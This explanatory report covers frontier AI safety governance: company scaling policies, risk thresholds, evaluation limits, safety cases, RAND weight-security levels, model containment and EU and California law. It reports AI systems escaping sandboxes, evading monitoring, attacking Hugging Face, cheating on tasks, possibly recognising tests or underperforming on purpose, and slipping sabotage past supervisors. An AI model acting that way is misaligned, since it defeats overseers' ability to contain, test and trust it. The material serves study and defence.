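Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. A rewrite in February 2026 split this commitment into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

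Anthropic's new policy promises delays in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their precautions. In a close race against a careless rival, which may well be the most likely and most dangerous case, the company says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

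Other parts of the policy are stronger. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, disclose where it has redacted the public version, and show the full text to at least 200 employees. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on comparisons with rivals, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research centre, welcomes the extra transparency but notes that it still depends largely on what the company reports about itself. GovAI worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. That is fair, although breaking a promise can have consequences for a company that changing a plan usually doesn't.

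OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework was also mixed. According to Fortune, the company had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. The new version allowed it to release high-risk models with suitable safeguards. It also moved political persuasion out of the framework and into the company's terms of service. But the critique of the new version described its structure as more sensible and endorsed its attention to misaligned models inside the company.

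OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary policy, but it still had to address a very similar risk when it wrote for regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU, includes risk tiers for "harmful manipulation".

Google's April 2026 revision added the lower "tracked" levels, which trigger some safeguards before a model reaches the main threshold. It also recommended stronger security against insiders and well-funded criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent assessment, considers the revision an improvement but calls the new governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph and does not name who decides whether a risk is acceptable.

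### Deriving a threshold from a tolerable risk

In principle, numbers could replace words such as "significant" and "acceptable". Someone would first decide how much extra harm society should tolerate from a model, then work back to the level of capability that would cause that much harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals attempt ten serious attacks a year, that 0.1% of attempts succeed, and that each success causes $5 billion in damage. The expected loss is 10 × 0.001 × $5 billion, or $50 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 0.5%, the expected loss rises by $200 million, to $250 million a year.

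Suppose the government will tolerate at most $50 million of added loss. With ten attempts, each causing a $5 billion loss if it succeeds, that allows the success rate to rise by 0.1 percentage points. Any model that would push the rate above 0.2% has crossed the threshold. The developer's safeguards must then prevent three-quarters of the extra successes to bring the added loss from $200 million down to $50 million.

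The inputs to this calculation are mostly guesses. If the number of attempts and the damage from each could both be ten times higher or lower, the added loss could be anything from $2 million to $20 billion a year, and the government's limit lies well inside that range. The two errors are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction. But even if each tenfold range is 90% likely to contain the true value and the errors are independent, the combined 90% range runs from about $8 million to $5 billion (assuming bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale). A developer could therefore choose defensible inputs that put its model above or below the limit.

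The calculation is still useful for showing what people disagree about. One expert may expect many more attacks, while another thinks each would do less damage. The fivefold rise in the success rate doesn't depend on either guess, so a regulator could set the limit on that ratio instead. But a ratio leaves out the scale of the harm. Doubling the chance of a disaster may not matter if the chance was one in a billion, but it would if the chance was one in ten.

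A well-founded risk estimate needs measured failure rates and a way to combine them, as in aviation. American regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Flying a new aircraft for that long is impractical, so engineers calculate the risk from how often its parts fail. If an aircraft had three independent hydraulic systems, and each failed once in 1,000 hours, all three would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

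Safeguards on an AI model also come in layers, but nobody can assume that they fail independently. If refusals, filters and monitoring each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. But a prompt that disguised a weapons question as fiction might get past all of them for the same reason, and then as many as one attack in ten could succeed. The engineers can multiply failure rates because they know the rate for each part and have good reason to think the parts fail independently.

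Governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power and aviation, but the three frameworks leave that decision to the companies that want to release the models. The companies do not express the acceptable level as a number. A regulator that can't yet defend an exact limit could still require developers to publish their risk estimates, with ranges, so that outsiders could see which assumption the decision depended on.

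### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers send 300 dangerous requests to a model and its safeguards block all of them. The testers can then be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%, because safeguards that fail 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 300 requests (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred versions of one question are closer to a single trial than to 300, and attackers look for prompts that work and share them, rather than choosing prompts at random. A person who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

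Measuring whether a model helps attackers is harder still. In the worked example, the success rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%. Even at the higher rate, if 300 volunteers each tried a harmless stand-in for the attack with the model's help, there would be a 22% chance that all of them would fail. Each trial might also take weeks of laboratory work. Developers therefore rely on substitutes. METR lists several used for biology, including short trials with novices, comparisons between a model's answers and those of experts, and standard question sets. A good score on these makes real danger more plausible, but someone still has to judge how much closer the model's correct answers bring an attacker to a working weapon.

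A positive result is much easier to interpret than a negative one. Astra's escape from a hardened browser proved that it could escape, without the need for a confidence interval. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a failed attempt is only evidence that the model did not show it with the instructions and tools it was given. A sensible rule therefore applies when a developer cannot rule out the ability, as OpenAI's did on 7 August, and does not wait for proof.

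### Abilities that tests miss

Evaluators call bringing out a model's abilities "elicitation", and it's easy to do badly. In the published history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations in the first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering and taking the best of several attempts. Extra attempts can make a big difference, because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Google warns that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than the company puts into its assessments.

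Abilities can also appear between tests. Google therefore sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones, to warn that a model may reach a main threshold before the next full assessment. Anthropic's first policy set a specific safety margin, but in 2024 the company dropped it because there was too little scientific basis for a precise figure, and doubled the interval between comprehensive tests to six months. A margin that covers six months has to be large, because the length of task that models can complete would grow almost threefold in that time if it doubles every four months, as METR's earlier measurements suggested.

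The most difficult problem is that a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and, as bait, nearby security systems they could attack instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took the bait in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved or better at noticing bait, and its score would be the same either way.

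Evaluators can look for further evidence in the model's written reasoning. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though the review found many cases of cheating (*Progress Report*, 2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, which gave METR more confidence in them. Reviews of a model's reasoning may not remain reliable, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring when testers push it to.

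Even an honest, fully elicited model can be hard to measure if its work takes days to check. METR rates a model by how long skilled people need for the tasks it can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found in November that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Expense may be part of the difficulty. Having three people attempt each of 50 tasks, at 25 hours per attempt, would mean paying for 3,750 hours of skilled work, or about two working years, and the tasks might soon be too easy for the next generation of models.

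The METR update included tasks whose success cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results give some reassurance that AI cannot yet replace a whole research team, but they depend on the opinions of a few experts. A threshold for automated research needs good measurements of this kind of judgement, which existing tests measure worst.

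### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic has tried to avoid this problem by also tracking the pace of progress. It will consider its threshold for automated AI research crossed if models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. At double the rate, two years' normal progress happens in one. If better methods and more computing power normally give the equivalent of nine times the training resources in a year, double the rate would give 81 times, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first.

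METR's estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold. It put the company at about twice the historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The low end is well short of the threshold, and the high end is well past the required speed. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI itself, according to a summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Anthropic's definition also requires a forecast, because the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A July 2026 revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep the overall pace steady.

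Outsiders can do little to check whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for AI R&D acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. Crossing the threshold would oblige Anthropic to obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed it. In February, the company acknowledged that ruling out that it had crossed an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. A regulator who copied the definition into law would gain very little without access to the underlying data.

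### Safety cases

If no single test can show that a model is safe, a developer can put all its evidence into a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google requires a safety case for any model that reaches a main threshold, in most cases before public release. Anthropic used to write fixed lists of safeguards for future models but found them too rigid, and now asks for a "strong argument" instead.

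The argument begins with a specific claim and breaks it into smaller ones that somebody can check. For the invented government limit, the main claim would be that releasing the model adds no more than $50 million a year in expected losses. The developer might support it with four others:

- Without safeguards, the model raises the success rate of attacks to no more than 0.5%. The evidence would be trials with volunteers, along with records showing how hard the evaluators tried to bring out the model's abilities.
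- The safeguards prevent at least three-quarters of the extra successes. The evidence would be attempts by skilled outsiders to get round them.
- Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without its safeguards.
- If any of this proves wrong after release, the developer will notice and can restrict the model in time.

Setting out the argument this way exposes gaps that a list of test scores would hide. For example, a filter that blocks every test prompt provides no evidence for the third claim. The developer also has to explain why the evidence is enough, and critics can challenge specific claims. A case that depends on several claims is weaker than any one of them. If each of the four claims is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%.

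Developers need different kinds of evidence that their models are safe as the models improve. Anthropic expects its first arguments that its models pose little risk of sabotage to rely mainly on their inability to do serious damage. Once that is no longer believable, the developer would have to show that it restricts and monitors what the models do, or that they have no tendency to deceive. When AI systems can automate research, they may have produced much of the evidence themselves, and Anthropic says its analysts should then consider whether the systems have manipulated it.

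Developers still write their own safety cases, and a team that has spent months building a model will tend to look for reasons to release it. A long document full of evidence can be persuasive even if it is wrong. Outside reviewers can help, provided they see the evidence. The developer can also write down in advance what would invalidate its safety case, such as a successful jailbreak that it can't fix within a week, and commit to restricting the model if that happens. Google's framework allows the company to update a safety case after release in response to new incidents, but does not list the findings that would force it to withdraw a model.

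In the example, most of the other claims depend on the claim about theft. If someone copies the weights, the 75% reduction disappears, the added loss returns to at least $200 million a year, and no one can recall the copy.

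## Protecting model weights and computing systems

Filters, monitoring and account bans work only while the developer runs the model. Thieves who copy the weights can run the model on their own machines, where nobody else sees what they ask, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. They also avoid the cost of training, which is most of the expense. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words.

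A thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and nobody can recall a file that has spread online. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time.

Weights are nevertheless easier to guard than most of an AI company's secrets, because they are so large. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying would take 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice. The model could still send its users about 170,000 words of plain text a second under that limit.

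### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry for *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and estimates how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It defines a security level (SL) for each class, which is the protection needed to stop that class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

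| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, logs of sensitive actions, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
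| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 can involve the same state attacker making different levels of effort. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve their greatest efforts for a handful of targets. A developer therefore needs to know how much a state wants its model as well as what the state can do.

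SL4 also adds confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though the technology wasn't ready for production in 2024.

They agreed much less about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. The arithmetic above supports limits where a model only sends text, but a company that trains one model across several sites has to move far more data between them.

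Public records are too incomplete to settle these disputes. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public. The security levels are therefore informed judgements, and adopting every measure on the SL4 list doesn't prove that a company would withstand an attack by a state.

### What ordinary security standards miss

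ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, works much like the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation decides which of its systems to include, assesses the risks, and chooses controls for areas such as access rights, suppliers and incident response. It must explain any of the standard's reference controls it leaves out, and an outside auditor can certify the result. The standard is a sensible foundation and overlaps heavily with SL1 and SL2.

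ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't specify which attackers an organisation must be able to stop. RAND observes that flexible frameworks let organisations reach very different conclusions about how much security they need. That is reasonable when a company is mainly protecting its own finances, but less so when much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate therefore doesn't guarantee any particular level of protection.

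General standards also cover few of the threats specific to AI. An attacker can train a copycat model on a system's answers without access to the weights, or use a prompt to make the system run malicious code. Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that it broadly follows ISO/IEC 27001 but has extended it to cover risks to model weights. A regulator could reasonably accept the certificate as evidence of sound basic security practices, then ask which of the five attackers the company's defences have been realistically tested against.

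### A draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected some of the necessary measures to take around five years. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

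The draft puts the developer's research on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent thieves from removing the weights quickly even if every other defence failed. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model at several sites.

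Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip designs. They want a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This seems a good way to handle uncertainty, because a developer can prepare the buildings before accepting all the daily restrictions. MATS, an AI safety research programme, reports that the team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with developers.

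The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data. RAND expected SL5 to need help from the national security community, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it.

Guarding the weights would still leave the company's methods exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that learned the latest techniques could save years of work, and an employee might reveal one in a casual conversation. The two highest levels of protection for these techniques could involve restricting researchers' travel and communication,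 which would affect daily work more than guarding the weights does.

### Choosing a level

A developer can choose a security level by asking who would want the model, what they could do with it, and how much a stronger defence would cost. In an example with invented figures, a company is deciding whether to move from SL3 to SL4. The upgrade would cost $1.5 billion a year, with $0.5 billion for equipment and staff and $1 billion from slower research. The company expects to build three models, one after another.

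| What the model can do | Most likely thief | Damage if stolen | Yearly chance of theft at SL3 | At SL4 | Expected loss averted each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters and routine code | Opportunists | $0.1 billion | 1% | 0.5% | $0.5 million |
| Help criminals exploit known flaws | Criminal groups | $5 billion | 3% | 1% | $100 million |
| Find and exploit unknown flaws unaided | States | $100 billion | 10% | 4% | $6 billion |

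Only the third model justifies SL4. Greater ability raises both the damage from a theft and the chance that a capable attacker will attempt one, so the benefit of protection grows faster than the damage does. At the third model's theft rates, the upgrade to SL4 breaks even when a theft would cause $25 billion in damage. SL3 is probably excessive for the first model, and SL2 would be enough.

Timing can matter as much as cost. If SL4 takes 18 months to build and the third model will be ready in six, the company will have a powerful model without adequate protection for a year. Going ahead at SL3 for that year would add $6 billion to the expected loss. Waiting would delay the model's benefits and might let a less careful rival develop a similar model first. The company could avoid most of this dilemma by starting work on SL4 while the second model was still its best.

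However, it would have little financial reason to start early, because it would pay the $1.5 billion itself, while most of the $6 billion in averted losses would have fallen on other people. This is a good argument for a binding standard.

The security level should also depend on the most dangerous version of a model, which may never go on sale. Developers keep some copies without safeguards for testing and deliberately train others to misbehave. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, recommends stronger default protection, roughly SL4 or higher, for internal models that pose more risk than the company's leading public one. Protecting a few dangerous copies this way would disrupt less research than moving the whole company to SL4. But the company would first need a complete list of its internal models, and the essay warns that it may never evaluate some of them.

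### What developers promise and what they do

No frontier developer publishes enough for outsiders to check its security level (SL). *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. The director of the SL5 Task Force gave a slightly lower personal estimate in the talk *Security*, saying that most companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of its security. Its February report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access to weights, and a ban on unapproved software on employees' devices. The company aims to stop most non-state attackers. Its goal excludes state programmes that specifically target it, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and insiders with continuing access to systems that process the weights. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders,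 so the company's stated goal falls short of SL3 on this point, even though some of its controls resemble those of SL4.

In its scaling policy, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI that could automate research or replace the rare experts needed to design new biological and chemical weapons. This is one of the industry-wide recommendations that the company will not promise to follow alone.

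The most valuable models may also arrive before the defences they need. Anthropic says in its safety roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027, but the company's target for a broad improvement in security is July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. The prototypes mostly left out the physical security that SL5 would require.

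Recent lapses show that written controls can fail in practice. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access to that model for about two weeks and that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took the weights, but the contractors had some of what someone stealing them would want, because the model was running without its biological filters.

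The missing filters were a separate failure that the company took eleven months to notice, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report. Anthropic disclosed both failures itself, so they are weak evidence that its security is worse than that of companies that disclose less. They more strongly support the view that a standard should require regular tests of whether each control is switched on.

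### Containing the model

Since the agent incidents of 2026, security teams have had to prepare for a model escaping from their systems, as well as for the human intruders they traditionally plan for. Anthropic now lists both theft and its own models hacking their way out of its systems among the risks it must defend against.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as an insider, and many of the defences against human insiders also apply to it. For example, a network with no outside connections restricts both. But their first draft includes no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI, and some protections against theft would not contain a model. Limiting outgoing data to one megabyte a second makes it slow to steal two terabytes of weights, but the commands for a cyberattack may take up only a few kilobytes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did serious harm without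 taking their own weights anywhere. A containment standard therefore has to restrict which systems a model can reach, as well as how much data it can send.

A standard should also require several barriers to keep a model inside its test environment. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one barrier, the configuration of the environment, in the incidents it reported in July. It has since added software that can block an escape attempt as it happens, end the task and alert a person. It also asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision.

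Human approval is a weak safeguard when the work is routine. In February, Anthropic reported that employees who reviewed its coding agent's commands had grown less careful, probably because they almost never found anything malicious, and that most users approved simple commands automatically. An AI supervisor flagged around 10,000 items a week. After further AI filtering, a researcher read summaries of what remained and about 20 full transcripts. The supervisor was useful but missed about 9% of subtle sabotage attempts in one test with simulated attacks. All of these practices could comply with a standard that required only "human oversight".

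Attackers or a misaligned model might also tamper with a model's weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a prototype that checks whether a system's answers come from a particular set of weights, so that the company could detect whether someone had secretly replaced them. This check can't establish that the original model was safe.

### When anyone can download the weights

Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights. *Securing AI from exfiltration* points out that most known frontier models from China are released this way. Outsiders can then study, adapt and run the models without the developer's permission. But the developer can't monitor the models or recall them if a danger emerges, and RAND notes that guarding particular copies becomes pointless. Any safeguards meant to take the place of security therefore have to be in place before publication.

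One substitute is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. This is unlikely to remove the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks completely, because a model that is good at programming can probably work out much of what its developer left out.

Someone with the weights could also train the missing material back in. Before publishing the weights, developers can estimate this risk by removing the safeguards and training the model further in the dangerous subject themselves. The modified model's results are more relevant than the original's score, because users will be free to make the same changes. Developers could also offer the model through their own service for a few months before publishing the weights, so that independent testers could look for problems while the weights could still be withheld.

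A regulator could apply the same threshold to open and closed models. If a model is dangerous enough to need SL4 when its developer keeps it private, publishing it would give every criminal group the weights that SL4 is meant to keep even from states. The main exception is a model whose abilities are already freely available elsewhere, since another copy adds little risk. This exception also applies to closed models. The owner of the third model in the worked example gains much less from spending $1.5 billion a year to protect it once somebody publishes an equally capable model.

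## Deciding whom the law covers and what it requires

A government that wants to require safeguards has to decide which companies must adopt them, ideally before one of those companies builds a dangerous model. Nobody can measure danger directly, so legislators use substitutes: the computing power a developer spent on training, the company's revenue, what the model can do, or what people use it for. Each substitute covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones.

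### Counting computing power

The main laws in Europe and the United States start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

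Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could have a significant impact across the EU. California's SB 53 applies only above 10^26. This model would be well above the EU threshold but at only about a third of California's.

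The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as a measure because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. Developers can estimate this number fairly easily before training starts, whereas test scores are available only afterwards. But the Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for ability, and it allows exceptions. It normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations, but not if the model can only transcribe speech.

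The result depends heavily on a model's design. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion at a time, its training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, putting it below the European threshold even though it would keep much of its ability.

Fixed thresholds also go out of date, missing some dangerous models while covering more ordinary ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 27 months, so a model with a dangerous ability could fall below California's 10^26 threshold. Meanwhile, as developers gain access to more computing power, models that are no longer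 exceptional cross the European threshold of 10^25. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of part of the EU's Code of Practice, includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5–15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 within a few years.

The Commission can change the European threshold, but it had not done so as of the July 2026 text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which includes that summer's amendments to the AI Act. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

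### Later training and heavy use

Bengio and colleagues point out that developers increasingly improve their models after the original training run. Both laws are meant to allow for this. The EU counts cumulative training compute, and SB 53 explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would cross California's threshold.

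Training compute is a less useful measure when somebody else does the later training. Suppose a company downloads a published frontier model and spends 10^24 operations making it better at hacking. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that person has used or intends to use, so the company could argue that the law does not cover it, even if the modified model is more dangerous than the original. Training compute is also a poor measure of a small model's ability when a developer has cheaply trained that model on a stronger model's answers.

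Computing power used while a model is answering creates a larger gap. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models work through more intermediate steps has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the 400-billion-parameter model produces a million tokens on one hard problem, it uses 8 × 10^17 operations, or about one 45-millionth of the computing power used to train it. This extra computation could determine whether the model solves the problem, but it would be far too small to affect the model's classification even if the law counted it.

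A threshold cannot account for how much computing power a model will use, because users decide that after the developer has classified the model. Tests can do better. The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluators to vary the computing power a model uses during a test and to try at least as hard to draw out its abilities as a likely attacker would.

### Revenue, ability and use

SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. That figure includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large firm cannot avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. The threshold spares small companies a good deal of paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do.

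Suppose a new company raises $5 billion from investors and trains a model above California's threshold, but has not yet sold anything. It must publish basic facts about the model on release, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish a safety framework. The law's civil penalty applies only to large developers, so the company would face no specific fine for breaching the duties it does have. A company with an identical model and $600 million in revenue from an unrelated business would have to meet every requirement.

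Newsom objected that SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024, covered only the largest models. The law he signed a year later is open to the same objection. Its text acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

New York's legislature first chose a different financial test. Its original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If computing prices halved, a $120 million training run would cost $60 million, and the bill would no longer cover an equally dangerous model. The final version uses California's definitions.

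A model's abilities are closer than its training compute to what a safety law is meant to control. The European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. But a developer cannot know what a model can do until it has built and tested it, and some precautions should be in place before then. A developer could also test half-heartedly to avoid regulation. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers could apply a new definition before training, how simple it would be, and whether outsiders could verify it. A definition based on compute does well on the first two criteria, while one based on ability does badly on at least the first.

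Rules based on use suit a hiring tool, which the EU regulates as "high-risk" because of how employers use it. They are much less suitable for a model with thousands of uses, and criminals who plan to use a model for cyberattacks will not disclose it to regulators.

The most practical approach is to use training compute to decide who must test and report, then use the test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to keep the power to change both the number and the measure itself. If the initial duties are light, the threshold can be fairly low, because making the developer of a harmless model run some tests and file a report does far less harm than exempting a dangerous model could.

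### What Europe requires

The AI Act gives developers of systemic-risk models four main duties. They must test their models, including by trying to make them fail; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and the equipment they run on. These duties apply whether or not a developer signs the Code of Practice, which is voluntary and fills in the details. A developer that doesn't sign can show in another way that it complies with the Act. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reports that Meta chose not to sign.

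A company that follows the Code first writes a framework setting out its risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and its forecast of when a model will reach the next tier. For every model, it must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks.

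The company then tests the model, normally with the help of independent evaluators. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests, and evaluators should have access to a version with the fewest safeguards. A company can do without independent evaluators if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when judging the risk.

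Under the Code, the company must then decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that understate the model's abilities. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges that they are. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to withhold or withdraw the model. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge the company's judgment. The Office generally receives the full report by the time the model goes on the market.

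The Code's security rules require developers to protect their models against at least insiders and a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. These roughly match the attackers at RAND's third security level, SL3. This minimum is modest for a model that a state might want to steal, but developers must consider stronger attackers as their models improve. The Code also treats AI models as possible insiders and requires measures to stop them from copying their own weights out of the company. A model is exempt from the security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one.

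According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Models already on sale when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (RiskTemplate, 2026).

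### What California and New York require

SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. The law (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. The company must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model.

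The law sets no minimum for any of this. For instance, a developer must explain how it approaches outside assessment but does not have to hire an assessor. Because a company must comply with its own framework, a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. A developer could far more easily break a promise to pause training within 24 hours of a specified test result than a promise to "strongly consider" a pause. Companies can also weaken a framework, as long as they publish the change and the reason within 30 days. The European Code reduces this problem by requiring methods that are at least state of the art.

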